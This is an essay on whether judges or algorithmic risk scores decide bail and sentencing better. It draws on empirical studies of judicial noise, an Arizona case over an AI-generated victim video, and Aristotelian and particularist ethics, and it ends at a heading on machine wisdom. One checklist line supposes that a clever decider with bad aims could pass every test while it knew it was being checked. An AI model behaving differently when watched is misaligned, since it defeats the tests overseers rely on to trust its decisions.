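The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example of a fact that should override a formula in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). An equation gives a 90 per cent chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. Then we learn that he has just broken his leg. We should ignore the equation, even though it may predict very well for professors in general. Broken legs are too rare for anyone to have estimated their effect on cinema attendance from the data, but we can infer it from what we know about broken legs.

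A bail judge might see a man with many missed court dates and a high risk score. Since his arrest, he has had a stroke, and his daughter has moved in and will drive him to court. A sensible judge would not rely on the score.

Dawes, Faust and Meehl argued in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989) that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula find too many exceptions, and so do worse than if they always followed it. Suppose a formula makes yes-or-no forecasts and is right five times in six in ordinary cases. A judge overrides it in 20 cases. Two are real exceptions, and the formula was wrong in both. The other 18 are ordinary, and the formula was right in 15 and wrong in three. Her overrides therefore correct five forecasts and spoil 15. With yes-or-no forecasts, an override helps only when the formula is more likely to be wrong than right in that case, which is a demanding standard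 if the formula is good.

It's easy to see why judges would fail to meet it. Every defendant's story contains something unusual. Judges also get little feedback. In laboratory studies that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review, lay people given the same facts as an algorithm predicted reoffending fairly well when they were told after each case whether they had been right, but considerably worse when they weren't. A judge may never hear what became of the people she released, and she cannot learn what the people she jailed would have done if released.

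### Outcomes that nobody observes

Researchers face the same gap when a judge jails a defendant before trial, because the records can't show whether he would have come back to court if released. Computer scientists call this the selective labels problem, because the "label", or recorded outcome, exists only for people whom a judge chose to release. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) illustrates the problem with bail, where past decisions hide some of the outcomes that risk tools are supposed to predict.

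A judge might see 100 defendants with identical records, release 60 and jail 40. Of the 60 released, 12, or 20 per cent, miss court. If her reasons for jailing the other 40 had nothing to do with their risk, about 20 per cent of them would have missed court too. But if she jailed people who had told a relative that they planned to leave the state, perhaps half of them would have missed court, and the risk for the whole group would be 32 per cent instead of 20. The records are the same in both cases, and a researcher who assumes that the jailed resemble the released will conclude that the judge's choices achieved nothing, even if she chose very well.

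Statisticians can fill in the missing outcomes, but according to *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026), all their methods depend on assumptions that nobody can verify.

Random assignment of cases helps a great deal. In New York City, the judge a defendant gets depends mostly on who is working when his case comes up, so over many cases a lenient judge and a strict one see much the same mix of people. Suppose each hears 1,000 cases:

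| | Lenient judge | Strict judge | Lenient judge's cases, with the riskiest 100 of those she released jailed as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailed | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| Released | 900 | 800 | 800 |
| Missed court | 180 | 150 | 125 |

The strict judge jailed 100 more people than the lenient judge and prevented 30 missed court dates. For the last column, a researcher uses an algorithm to rank the 900 people the lenient judge released by risk, and asks what would have happened if the riskiest 100 had been jailed. Records show that 55 of those 100 missed court, so jailing them would have prevented 55 missed dates instead of 30. The researcher doesn't have to guess how a jailed person would have behaved, because all 100 were released.

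This method can't help with people whom even the most lenient judges jail. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that some defendants have practically no chance of release, for instance because they are legally ineligible for bail, so there is no released group to compare them with.

### New York's judges against an algorithm

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues used a comparison of this kind to study 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They trained an algorithm on part of the data to predict who would fail to appear in court, and tested it on other cases. New York law allowed bail judges to consider only the risk of failure to appear, so the "crime" in the study's main results is a missed court date.

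The algorithm gave the riskiest 1 per cent of defendants a 62.6 per cent chance of missing court, and judges released almost half of them. Of those released, 56.3 per cent missed court, which suggests the judges knew little that was reassuring about them beyond what the data showed.

Another possible explanation is that judges tolerate a lot of risk. If so, a stricter judge should jail everyone a lenient judge would jail, plus the riskiest of the rest. Kleinberg and colleagues sorted judges into five groups by leniency. The extra defendants jailed by the second most lenient group, compared with the most lenient, could all have come from the riskiest 12 per cent, but only a third did. Compared with the most lenient group, stricter judges raised the jailing rate by 13 percentage points and cut crime by 18.7 per cent. They could have achieved the same cut with an increase of 6.3 points by jailing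 people in order of predicted risk.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report from the published version that judges released defendants with a 75 per cent risk at nearly the same rate as those with a 48 per cent risk. Very few defendants can have had a risk that high, but the comparison fits the wider pattern, in which judges struggled most to tell high-risk people apart. They were most likely to release a high-risk person if his current charge was minor, and they tended to treat low-risk people with serious charges as dangerous.

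The simulated fall in crime from the previous section, up to 24.7 per cent with no more people in jail, assumes that the algorithm makes every decision. The algorithm could instead have jailed up to 41.9 per cent fewer people with no more crime. These figures are less secure than the comparison of lenient and strict judges, because the simulation releases some people whom judges had jailed. Kleinberg and colleagues had to estimate how those people would have behaved from the behaviour of similar people whom judges had released. They got similar results under fairly extreme assumptions about what the judges might have known. The algorithm could reduce racial disparities in jailing at the same time.

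To test whether unrecorded facts helped judges, Kleinberg and colleagues trained a second algorithm to predict judges' decisions from the recorded facts alone. This "predicted judge" weighs those facts roughly as real judges do, but has neither their unobserved information (*U*) nor their noise (*ε*). If *U* helped more than *ε* hurt, real judges should have outperformed the predicted judge, but it outperformed them by a wide margin. Whatever moved judges away from their usual pattern, whether mood or a defendant's appearance, made their decisions worse on average.

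Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, took a more cautious approach to the same New York decisions. A judge who releases a risky defendant may have private information about him, or may think jail so harmful that the risk is worth taking. Rambachan's test allows for both, within stated limits, and detects a mistake only if the two together could not explain the judge's choices. He estimates that at least 20 per cent of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* misreported this as algorithms being 20 per cent more accurate, but the figure is a share of judges.

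Rambachan's results also support full automation less than the simulation does. Automating only the decisions in which judges make systematic mistakes would improve on judges alone. Whether automating every decision would be better depends on how bad one considers each kind of error.

### The few who beat the algorithm

New York's results are averages over many judges, so some individual judges could still use unrecorded facts well. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) looked for such judges in a large mid-Atlantic city where judges see a risk score and a recommendation, which they can override.

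They compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. If a judge released 80 per cent of defendants, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had chosen which 80 per cent to release. Misconduct meant a missed court date or a new arrest. A judge who overrides the algorithm only to release more people, and otherwise agrees with its ranking, will do exactly as well as the algorithm. Any difference between them therefore comes from disagreement about which defendants are riskier.

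The algorithm would release some people whom the judge jailed, so selective labels are a problem here too. Angelova and colleagues again relied on nearly random assignment. Among defendants with scores below a given cutoff, some judges release more than others. Plotting the defendants' misconduct rate under each judge against that judge's release rate, and extending the trend to an imaginary judge who releases everyone, gives an estimate of the risk of the whole group, including those in jail. Without random assignment, the data would have been compatible with between 0 and 98 per cent of judges doing worse than the algorithm.

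An estimated 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70 per cent would have done at least as well by overriding at random. On average, overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 per cent of the usual rate. The other 10 per cent of judges did better than the algorithm. That is only about six people in a sample of 62, but their results suggest that some judges can improve a forecast by using information the data leave out.

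The stronger and weaker judges used the recorded facts in much the same way. They overrode the algorithm about equally often and for defendants who looked similar in the data, so their use of other information probably explains the gap between them. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of whether someone will appear in court. They gave too little weight to the aggravating factors that pretrial officers flag in about 10 per cent of cases, usually because they think the defendant threatens the community. In a survey, the weaker judges also put far more importance on demographic facts such as race, while the stronger ones put more on mental health, substance abuse and what the defendant could afford to pay.

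The weaker judges were also more easily swayed by other defendants' cases. After hearing a case in which police had arrested a defendant for a serious violent offence while he was on bail, they became much more likely to jail low-risk people. The earlier case was vivid but had almost no bearing on the person now in front of them. Jailing more low-risk people had no detectable effect on misconduct once the release rate was taken into account.

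A court could not easily identify the stronger judges from their CVs. They resembled the others in age, politics and experience, although they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. It might be easier to find out what they know, because much of their "private" information was written in the pretrial agency's report, though the algorithm didn't use that information. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, when Angelova and colleagues added some of it to a model, the model got better at predicting the stronger judges' decisions. Some of what looks like human insight may therefore come from facts that nobody has yet added to the data.

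Angelova and colleagues found similar results within groups defined by age, race, education and seriousness of charge, and also when they counted only violent arrests. This makes it less plausible that the judges were pursuing goals the comparison left out, such as mercy towards the young, rather than trying to minimise misconduct. It can't rule out mercy prompted by unrecorded facts, though. Algorithms also don't always do better than judges. In the field trial of the Public Safety Assessment, judges deciding alone made fewer errors about reoffending than the tool's recommendations did.

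### Influences that should make no difference

Bail studies infer noise from the results of bail decisions. Other research, some of it on sentencing itself, looks for specific influences that nobody would defend.

For *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study* (1974), Partridge and Eldridge sent the same case files to 50 American federal judges. For one extortionist, the proposed sentences ranged from three years in prison to 20 years and a $65,000 fine. The judges may each have been consistent, since a judge who always cares more about deterrence will regularly give longer sentences. But the offender does not deserve an extra 17 years because of which judge heard his case.

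Anchoring is a more clearly irrational influence. People's estimates drift towards a number they have just seen, even a meaningless one. For *Playing Dice with Criminal Sentences* (2006), Englich, Mussweiler and Strack asked German legal professionals to choose a sentence in a shoplifting case after rolling dice to determine the prosecutor's demand. The researchers had loaded the dice to total either three or nine. Sentences averaged about five months among those who rolled three and nearly eight among those who rolled nine. The participants had rolled the dice themselves, so they had every reason to know that the number was meaningless. The case was invented, however, and they might take more care with a real offender.

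Race and elections both affect judges' decisions. Using New York's nearly random assignment of judges, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, attribute two-thirds of the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants to the disparate impact of the decisions themselves rather than to differences in risk. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain just before the vote and returned to normal soon afterwards, with little change in misconduct by defendants. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite evidence that a ruling one way makes the next slightly more likely to go the other, which suggests that judges may occasionally commit the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of similar outcomes makes a different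 one due.

The most famous evidence of noise is also among the weakest. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) examined 1,112 rulings by Israeli parole judges. The share of rulings in the prisoner's favour started at about 65 per cent, fell nearly to zero by the end of each session, and returned to about 65 per cent after a food break. Many people concluded that hunger makes judges rule against prisoners.

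Weinshall-Margel and Shapard replied in *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions* (2011) that the order of cases was not random. Prisoners without lawyers usually came last before a break, and they tend to do worse whatever the time of day. Danziger and colleagues answered that the pattern remained after they controlled for legal representation. In *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* (2016), Glöckner noted that favourable rulings take longer. A judge who avoids starting a long case just before lunch will make fewer favourable rulings at the end of a session, and Glöckner's simulations showed that this could produce much of the drop. A swing from 65 per cent to almost nothing is too large to attribute to hunger when there are such ordinary alternatives, though judges may well become less generous as they tire. The argument that judges are noisy is therefore stronger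 without this finding.

### A video of the victim

On 30 September 2026, an Arizona appeal court ordered a new sentencing hearing for Gabriel Horcasitas because of an AI-generated video that the judge may have taken as information. A jury had convicted Horcasitas of manslaughter for shooting Christopher Pelkey in a road rage encounter in 2021. At the sentencing in May 2025, after nine relatives and friends had spoken, Pelkey's family played the video, in which a likeness of him addressed the court. According to CBS News' *Sentence tossed after man killed in 2021 "speaks" in AI video*, the likeness told Horcasitas that in another life they could probably have been friends, and said it believed in forgiveness. Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, suggested letting him speak for himself after she had struggled to work out what he would say.

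Judge Todd Lang said he "loved that AI" and referred to Pelkey's "obvious forgiveness" of the man who shot him. He then sentenced the man to ten and a half years, more than the nine prosecutors had asked for, according to KJZZ's *AI video of his victim played during trial* (2026).

*Arizona appeals court throws out sentence* (Bontke, 2026) reports that the appeal court upheld the conviction but not the sentence. The court found the video unreliable because it presented thoughts "created from the imaginings of the victim's sister" as though they came from Pelkey. KJZZ reports that the judges had no doubt that the video influenced the length of the sentence. Prosecutors deny that Lang took the video into account and are appealing to the state's supreme court.

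Horcasitas's lawyer, Kristen Reller, argued that the video gave the words an emotional weight and an air of authenticity they would have lacked if a relative had read them aloud. Her comparison helps separate *U* from *ε*. Wales knew her brother, so her belief that he would have forgiven his killer was information about him, and she could have told the court in her own voice. The face and voice in the video added no evidence that her belief was true. Yet Lang called the forgiveness "obvious", as if Pelkey himself had expressed it.

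Wales sees it differently. She told KJZZ that her family's job that day was to humanise her brother, and that being too emotional was the point. She is partly right, because a sentencing court has to consider the harm, and a judge who feels nothing about a death may not grasp how great the harm was. But nine real people who loved Pelkey had already told the court about it.

The appeal was possible partly because Lang praised the video aloud. If a judge is harsher because she slept badly or an earlier defendant was rude, the transcript won't show it, and a higher court has nothing to correct.

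### From bail to sentencing

Angelova and colleagues note that sentencing has several aims, so it is hard to say whether a judge who overrides the algorithm in sentencing has made a better or worse decision. The finding that 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm therefore does not mean that 90 per cent of sentences would improve if judges followed a risk score.

The bail results do, however, count against judges' forecasts at sentencing. A judge who locks up the 19-year-old burglar because she senses that he will do it again is making the same kind of prediction as a bail judge, over a longer period and with even less feedback. Unless she has a specific fact, such as a threat he made to a probation officer, those results suggest that she should trust a well-tested score over her impression. The evidence of noise also applies to sentencing, because dice and the previous defendant's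 crimes are as irrelevant to what someone deserves as they are to whether he will come to court.

Other results mean something different at sentencing. New York's bail judges went wrong partly by giving too much weight to the current charge, but judges are supposed to base a sentence mainly on the seriousness of the current offence, so the same habit could be right there. A fact can also matter to a sentence without helping to predict reoffending. Suppose the 19-year-old's friends told him that the house was empty and due for demolition, and he realised the truth only once they were inside. This might have no effect on his chance of reoffending, in which case a judge's attention to it would count as noise in a study of forecasts, but it would still make him less to blame.

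Unrecorded facts may therefore matter more at sentencing than at bail, because a fact can be relevant in more ways. But it is also harder to show that a judge uses them well. Angelova and colleagues could identify the six or so skilled judges because they could check whether defendants came back to court. Nobody can run the same check on a judge who takes four months off a sentence because of what the 19-year-old believed about the house. Her colleagues can only look at her reasons and ask whether the fact is true, whether it bears on blame, and whether she would have given it the same weight for a defendant she disliked.

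## Practical wisdom and the case the rule did not foresee

A judge who shortens the 19-year-old's sentence because he believed the house was awaiting demolition probably has no rule telling her to do so, or by how much. Aristotle held in the *Nicomachean Ethics* (about 350 BC) that some people can get such cases right through a developed capacity called *phronesis*, or practical wisdom. Some modern philosophers add that nobody could write this capacity out as a set of rules. If they are right, no programmer could finish the hand-written sentencing program that Thomsen defends. Their critics think that rules can handle more than these philosophers allow, or that judges' wisdom is too unreliable to depend on.

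### What Aristotle meant by practical wisdom

In Book VI of the *Ethics*, Aristotle contrasts practical wisdom with science and craft. Science is about things that could not be otherwise, and a scientist proves conclusions from first principles. We deliberate about what we might do or leave undone, not about whether the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles, and nobody can prove the answer to such a deliberation from first principles.

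Crafts such as building also deal with things that could be otherwise, but a craft aims at a separate product, while acting well is its own end. Deliberate mistakes show the difference, since a potter who makes a crooked bowl on purpose may be an excellent potter, but a judge who passes an unjust sentence on purpose is worse than one who does so by mistake. Practical wisdom is also broader than expertise in a field such as health, because it concerns the good life as a whole. A probation officer may know better than the judge what would keep the 19-year-old from reoffending, but the judge has to decide how much that matters compared with punishment and reparation.

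General knowledge is not enough for this. Someone who knows that light meats are healthy, but not which meats are light, helps a sick person less than someone who knows only that chicken is healthy. Similarly, a judge can know that immaturity reduces blame but fail to recognise it in a young man who answers her questions confidently. Aristotle calls this recognition a kind of perception, more like seeing that a figure is a triangle than like seeing a colour.

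Practical wisdom also takes time to develop. Aristotle observes that young people can be brilliant at mathematics, but nobody expects them to have practical wisdom, because it requires familiarity with particular cases, which comes from long experience. He concludes that we should listen to experienced people even when they can't prove what they say, since "experience has given them an eye". But judges get so little feedback that thirty years on the bench might give them an eye for justice or only a set of habits.

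On Aristotle's account, nobody can be practically wise without also having good character. He uses "cleverness" for the ability to find effective means to any goal, good or bad. A practically wise person needs both cleverness and the right goals, which come from virtue. Vice distorts those goals without our noticing. Pleasure and pain affect people's views about what to do, though not their views about triangles. A judge worried about her reappointment might sincerely come to see the defendant as more dangerous than he is.

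Reaching the right answer is not enough for good deliberation either, because a person can reach it from a false premise. Aristotle asks why we couldn't simply obey someone who has practical wisdom, just as patients get well by obeying doctors without studying medicine themselves. He replies that a person can do just things without being just, for instance by following the law unwillingly, and that a good person chooses the act for its own sake. For sentencing, this reply is only half convincing. If a mediocre judge copied a wiser colleague's sentence, the offender would still get the just number of months. But he would lack a judge who understood why the sentence was right and could take responsibility for it, which is part of bearing the moral weight of the decision.

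### Correcting a law that is too general

*Book 5* of the *Ethics* explains what to do when a law gives the wrong result. Laws are general, and on some subjects no general statement is correct in every case. The lawmaker must still legislate, so he relies on what is usually true, knowing that it will sometimes be wrong. Aristotle blames neither the law nor the lawmaker for this, because human affairs are too varied for anyone to do better. When the general words don't suit a case, the judge should add what the lawmaker would have said if he had been present. Aristotle calls this correction equity (*epieikeia*). It is a kind of justice, since it removes only the error that came from speaking generally, and it is better than strict legal justice.

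Suppose a statute made burglary more serious whenever the offender acted in a group. The lawmakers might have reasoned that several burglars are more frightening than one and encourage each other. The 19-year-old acted in a group of three, so the words apply to him. But his two friends were much older and had planned the burglary, and their influence is one of the main reasons to blame him less. A judge using equity would ask what the rule was for, and whether the lawmakers would have wanted it to lengthen his sentence as well as his friends'. They probably would have wanted it to lengthen his friends' sentences. Part of their reasoning still applies to him, because three intruders would have frightened the owners, had they come home, whoever was in charge. The judge might conclude that acting in a group made the foreseeable harm worse but made him less culpable.

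Having to ask what the lawmakers would have wanted restrains the judge. If the legislature had debated an exemption for young followers and voted it down, there would be no omission to correct, and a judge who exempted one anyway would be overruling the law. Usually there is no such record, so she has to guess, and she can easily assume that the lawmakers would have agreed with her.

Aristotle compares a decision made to fit the facts to a lead measuring strip used by builders on Lesbos, which bent to the shape of the stone. But a strip that bends to fit every stone can't show that a stone is crooked, a problem Aristotle doesn't mention. English sentencing law combines a fixed standard with some flexibility, since its guidelines are binding but have an exception for the interests of justice.

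### McDowell's argument that virtue has no rulebook

Equity, as Aristotle describes it, leaves most cases to the law. McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, makes a more radical claim, known as uncodifiability: no finite set of rules captures what a virtuous person would judge right in every case. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. A kind person reliably does what kindness requires, and does it because the situation requires it. She must be able to tell when it does, and a reliable ability to tell is a form of knowledge.
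2. A real virtue produces only right conduct. Sparing one person's feelings can violate another person's rights, so a truly kind person must also recognise when fairness matters more. The same is true of every other virtue, so virtue as a whole is a single ability to see what situations require.
3. If rules could state everything this person knows, we could derive each of her judgements from a rule and the facts of the case, as we derive the conclusion of a proof.
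4. However carefully we wrote the rules, cases would turn up in which applying them mechanically struck us as wrong, and not necessarily because we had changed our minds.
5. Therefore no set of rules states what she knows. When several concerns apply, she acts well by seeing which fact matters most here, and no ranking made in advance could tell her.

The fourth premise is the crux. McDowell thinks it should be obvious to anyone without the prejudice that a rational person must be consistent and that being consistent means following a rule someone could formulate. He spends most of his effort on this prejudice.

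He answers this with an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein. A pupil who has learned to "add 2" writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and continues correctly up to 1000, then writes 1004 and 1008. The pupil insists that he is doing the same as before, and nothing he wrote earlier rules that out. Our confidence that most people will write 1002 rests on a shared human sense of what counts as going on in the same way. It can't come from a rule working mechanically in their heads. If even arithmetic depends on this shared sense, a judge who relies on it without a formula isn't inconsistent for doing so.

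This answers an objection to the fourth premise but doesn't establish the premise. "Add 2" is a good rule, and people need a shared understanding to follow it too. The example shows that following a rule takes more than the rule itself, but there could still be a rule for every moral question. The best evidence for the premise is our experience of writing rules and then finding exceptions. Lawyers have a great deal of this experience, but it can't prove that every future rule will have exceptions.

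McDowell also rejects the usual picture of weighing. In a formula like the one that combined desert and risk, every consideration pushes the total up or down. McDowell's virtuous person often doesn't add considerations up, because what matters in the situation "silences" others that would count elsewhere. When a situation calls for courage, a courageous person sees the danger as no reason to run away, rather than as a reason that is outweighed. Similarly, if a crowd outside the court is demanding a long sentence, its anger should count for nothing with the judge, rather than count as a small reason that fairness outweighs. A program could give the crowd a weight of zero, but its programmer would need to specify in advance when each consideration drops out, and according to the argument, nobody can do that for every case.

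Wallace (1991), in *Virtue, Reason, and Principle*, replies that this attacks a caricature. People who believe in moral principles needn't think that anyone can apply them mechanically. A principle may tell you to help, but working out what would help takes judgement and imagination. Principles may also only set limits on what we do, without describing the whole of a good life, and limits seem easier to write down.

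Wallace then asks what moral judgement would be like without principles. A virtuous driver stops to push a stranger's car out of the snow, but wouldn't stop if she were taking an injured friend to hospital. If she couldn't explain the difference, it would be hard to believe that reason was guiding her. He therefore thinks the most promising version of McDowell's view treats the virtuous person as a kind of connoisseur. A wine expert has no formula for good wine, but can say what makes a particular bottle good.

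He sees two problems with connoisseurs of morality. Their expertise is believable only if they largely agree, and people in modern societies disagree a great deal about what morality requires. Their reasons may also make sense only to others with the same training, although morality is supposed to apply to everyone. Both problems are serious in a courtroom. We wouldn't trust wine experts who disagreed as much as the 50 federal judges did about the same extortionist. An offender also can't ignore a judge's sentence the way someone with no interest in wine can ignore wine experts.

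### When one fact counts both ways

Jonathan Dancy argues against moral rules on different grounds. His position, particularism, is that moral thought doesn't depend on a supply of principles. *Ethics without Principles*, a review of his 2004 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, highlights this formulation. His main argument, set out in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Moral Particularism*, starts from what he calls the holism of reasons, the view that a fact can be a reason for something in one case and no reason, or a reason against it, in another.

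If something looks red to you, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But if you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, the same appearance is a reason to believe it is blue. It no longer supports "red" at all, even as a weak reason that the drug outweighs. Reasons for action can reverse in the same way. The fact that something is illegal is usually a reason not to do it, but for someone protesting against an unjust law it may be a reason to do it. Dancy sees no reason why moral considerations should be different.

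The burglary seems to fit Dancy's claim that a fact can count in opposite directions within a single question, such as how much someone is to blame. Acting with others counts against the men who recruited the 19-year-old, and arguably in favour of the 19-year-old himself. Dancy's claim goes further than saying that youth raises risk but lowers blame, because risk and blame are separate questions.

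A generalist, someone who thinks that morality depends on principles, could respond by building the exception into the rule, so that acting in a group aggravates an offence unless older people led the offender into it. But then we might need another exception for a young man who was led into the first burglary and eagerly suggested the next. Dancy says this process has no obvious end. He adds that the extra clauses aren't themselves reasons. If you promised to help me move house, the promise is a reason to help. The fact that nobody forced you to promise isn't a further reason, though without it the promise might not count. The distinction is useful in philosophy, but the difficulty for someone drafting a guideline would be completing the list of clauses, which she could then use whether or not they counted as reasons.

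Another response is to look for a more basic reason that doesn't change. Perhaps it always matters how far the offender acted on his own initiative and how much he frightened people, and acting in a group matters only because it affects both. This seems right about the burglary. The philosopher W. D. Ross similarly thought that less basic duties derive from a few basic ones, such as keeping promises and not causing harm, which always count. Dancy doubts that even the basic reasons are constant. Wiping a torturer's brow while he works might be considerate, but that doesn't make it any better. He also gives the example of someone who has promised not to keep his next three promises.

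*Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry by the generalists Michael Ridge and Sean McKeever, gives a reply that is compatible with holism. Reasons might depend on context in a regular way. If a limited number of things count as reasons, and a limited number of conditions activate, cancel or reverse them, then someone could write all of it down. On one reading, Kant combined holism with an exceptionless principle, because he thought that making a person happy counts in favour of an action when it is consistent with the moral law and counts for nothing otherwise.

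They also argue that a wise person could hardly be reliable in new situations unless morality had such a pattern. Morality could have one even though wise people seem to perceive the answer, just as we can "see" that a sentence is ungrammatical even though grammar has rules. Some critics answer that wise people probably aren't that reliable in completely new situations, so there is less reliability to explain.

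The generalists seem to be right about the logic, since holism doesn't show that moral rules are impossible. But the particularists have a good practical point, because a court has to use the rules people have actually written, not the ones they could write in principle.

Both sides also accept that two cases can't differ morally unless they differ in some other way. If two burglars deserve different sentences, something about them or their offences must explain it. A table listing every possible case with the right sentence beside it would therefore never be wrong, but neither side would call it a principle, because it would be impossibly long and would explain nothing. They disagree about whether there is a pattern short enough for people to state and use. A further question is whether a system that learns from examples could pick up a pattern that nobody can state.

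### Arithmetic or synthesis

Courts have had a similar argument about how to calculate sentences. In *Markarian v The Queen* (2005), a High Court of Australia case, the offender had worked as a driver for a heroin dealer. He pleaded guilty and asked the judge to take four other offences into account. The judge sentenced him to two and a half years, but the prosecution appealed, and the New South Wales Court of Criminal Appeal raised the sentence to eight years, using a staged calculation.

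The High Court of Australia unanimously allowed his appeal and sent the case back to the lower court to reconsider. According to the court's summary, the sentencing judge had to weigh too many complex factors for arithmetic to be suitable. A majority preferred "instinctive synthesis", in which the judge considers all the competing factors together and arrives at a single sentence without giving each factor a number.

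The 19-year-old's case shows a problem with sentencing in stages, since the order of the stages can change the sentence. Suppose a court starts at 27 months and takes off six months for his youth and a third for his guilty plea. If it deals with youth first, he gets (27 − 6) × ⅔ = 14 months. If it deals with the plea first, he gets 27 × ⅔ − 6 = 12 months, which is short enough for the presumption that the court will suspend the term. Under English guidelines, the court deals with the plea after the mitigating factors, so he would get 14 months.

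Overlapping factors are harder to weigh. Youth reduces blame partly because young people are easily led. If the court takes six months off a defendant's sentence for his youth and another four for his friends' influence, it may be counting part of the same excuse twice. The size of the overlap depends on what he is like and how his friends persuaded him.

Synthesis allows for this, but it also makes mistakes harder to find. If a judge announces only the final figure, an appeal court can't tell whether she took off two months or eight for the offender's youth. The majority in *Markarian* did say judges must explain their reasoning, and accepted that some arithmetic could help with that in suitable cases. Justice Michael Kirby agreed that the appeal should succeed but objected to judges describing what they do as instinct. A Canadian judgment, *R v Hills* (2020), cites his objection alongside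 a remark by Justice Wakeling of Alberta's Court of Appeal that a sentence is not an intuitive response to "unknown and unarticulated values".

In the United States, the strongest judicial statement in favour of considering each offender individually came in a death penalty case, *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976). Four men robbed a convenience store, and one of them killed the cashier. James Woodson had stayed in the car as a lookout, and he said another of the men had forced him to take part. Two of the others, one of whom had gone into the store, pleaded guilty to lesser charges and testified for the prosecution. A jury convicted Woodson of first-degree murder, for which North Carolina law made death the automatic penalty.

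The Supreme Court struck down the law by five votes to four. The three justices who wrote the lead opinion held that respect for humanity requires a court to consider the offender's character and record, and the circumstances of the offence, before imposing a death sentence. They said an automatic penalty treated convicted people as a "faceless, undifferentiated mass".

They also doubted that the law had removed discretion. When the death sentence was automatic, some juries had refused to convict defendants they thought didn't deserve it, so they were still deciding who should die, without any standards to guide them. Prosecutors who offered pleas to some defendants and not others had a similar power. A rule without exceptions may therefore only move the judgement to people who don't have to explain it.

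The justices limited the requirement to capital cases because death is so different from any other penalty. They described individual sentencing in non-capital cases as enlightened policy, not a constitutional right, so *Woodson* would not have stopped a legislature from giving every burglar the same prison term.

### The case against relying on wise judges

Marvin Frankel, a federal trial judge in New York, attacked judicial discretion in *Criminal Sentences: Law Without Order* (1973). At the time, federal judges could usually choose any sentence up to a high maximum. Congress had not told them which purposes a sentence should serve, judges didn't have to give reasons, and offenders could rarely appeal the length of their sentences. Frankel thought this power intolerable in a society that claimed to live under the rule of law.

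In one of his stories, a judge read a defendant's file and provisionally decided on four years. At the hearing, the defendant read out a tirade against the judge and the court, and the judge gave him five. The judge was experienced, and he was responding to the particular person in front of him. He may even have felt that he was seeing the man's true character. He could not have learned from Aristotle's description of practical wisdom that he was merely annoyed.

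Frankel wanted a permanent commission to write sentencing rules. He also wanted a checklist of factors, with numerical grades where possible, and proper appeals. He even suggested that computers might help judges think in an orderly way. In 1984 Congress set up a sentencing commission, which wrote the federal guidelines.

The harsh numbers in the federal guidelines count against those guidelines, but not against guidelines in general. With guidelines, judges can treat similar offenders similarly, people can know in advance what punishment they risk, and an appeal court has something to compare a sentence with. Guidelines also let people who answer to the public decide how much youth should count. If a guideline gives youth the wrong weight, critics can see the mistake in print and a single amendment can correct it everywhere, whereas the same mistake by a judge may never be discovered.

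In the *Rhetoric*, Aristotle says that laws should leave as little as possible to judges. He argues that it is easier to find a few wise people to make laws than many to judge cases, that lawmakers have longer to think, and that judges are deciding about people they may like or hate. His account of equity therefore assumes that the law has already dealt with most cases.

Discretion can also hide bias. A judge might say she could see that one young man had been led astray while another was a ringleader. She may be right, or she may be reacting to their race, and calling her judgement wise doesn't show which.

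Frankel's criticisms are very strong against judges who have no guidance and give no reasons, but much weaker against a judge who normally follows a guideline and explains in writing why a case is different. The lead opinion in *Woodson* is strongest against rules that allow no exceptions. The best arrangement is therefore probably close to Aristotle's, with general rules for most cases and reasoned corrections for the rest. The corrections should be rare, because a judge who feels sympathy or anger is likely to see too many exceptions to a moral rule, just as people see too many exceptions to statistical formulas.

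### What a decider must be able to do

Aristotle, the modern philosophers and the lawyers disagree about rules, but together they suggest several things to check in anyone, or anything, that passes sentence:

- The decider notices important facts that nobody has pointed out. Testers could mention the friends' ages once, deep in a long file, and see whether this affects the sentence.
- The decider lets the effect of a fact depend on the rest of the case. Acting in a group should not count in the same way against the 19-year-old as against the men who recruited him.
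- Facts that should make no difference, such as the defendant's race or the result of a dice roll, make none.
- The decider follows a rule in ordinary cases, corrects it where its purpose clearly fails, and doesn't create exceptions that the legislature has considered and rejected.
- Similar offenders get similar sentences, and where they don't, the decider can name a difference that other people can examine.
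- The stated reasons are the real ones. If a judge says she reduced a sentence because the offender was young, she should give a longer one when the same file describes a man of 40.
- The decider has good aims and keeps to them under pressure. This is the hardest to test, because a clever decider with bad aims could pass every other test for as long as it knew that someone was checking.

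## Whether a machine could have practical wisdom

Most of the tests a court could run on a judge, such as checking whether a dice roll changes the sentence, would work just as well on a machine. A machine that passed them all would reliably reach good decisions, even in unfamiliar cases. Aristotle thought a wise person must also have good character and do the just thing for its own sake.

People who deny that a machine could be wise may therefore mean that today's systems judge badly, that no machine could ever judge well, or that a machine might judge well without being wise. These claims need different support. If a chatbot handles the 19-year-old's case badly, that is evidence against today's chatbots but hardly any evidence about what machines could do in twenty years. We would need an argument about the nature of computers or of morality to show that no machine could ever judge well.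 Someone certain that machines lack wisdom could still believe that they would pass better sentences than judges do.

### Principles and programs

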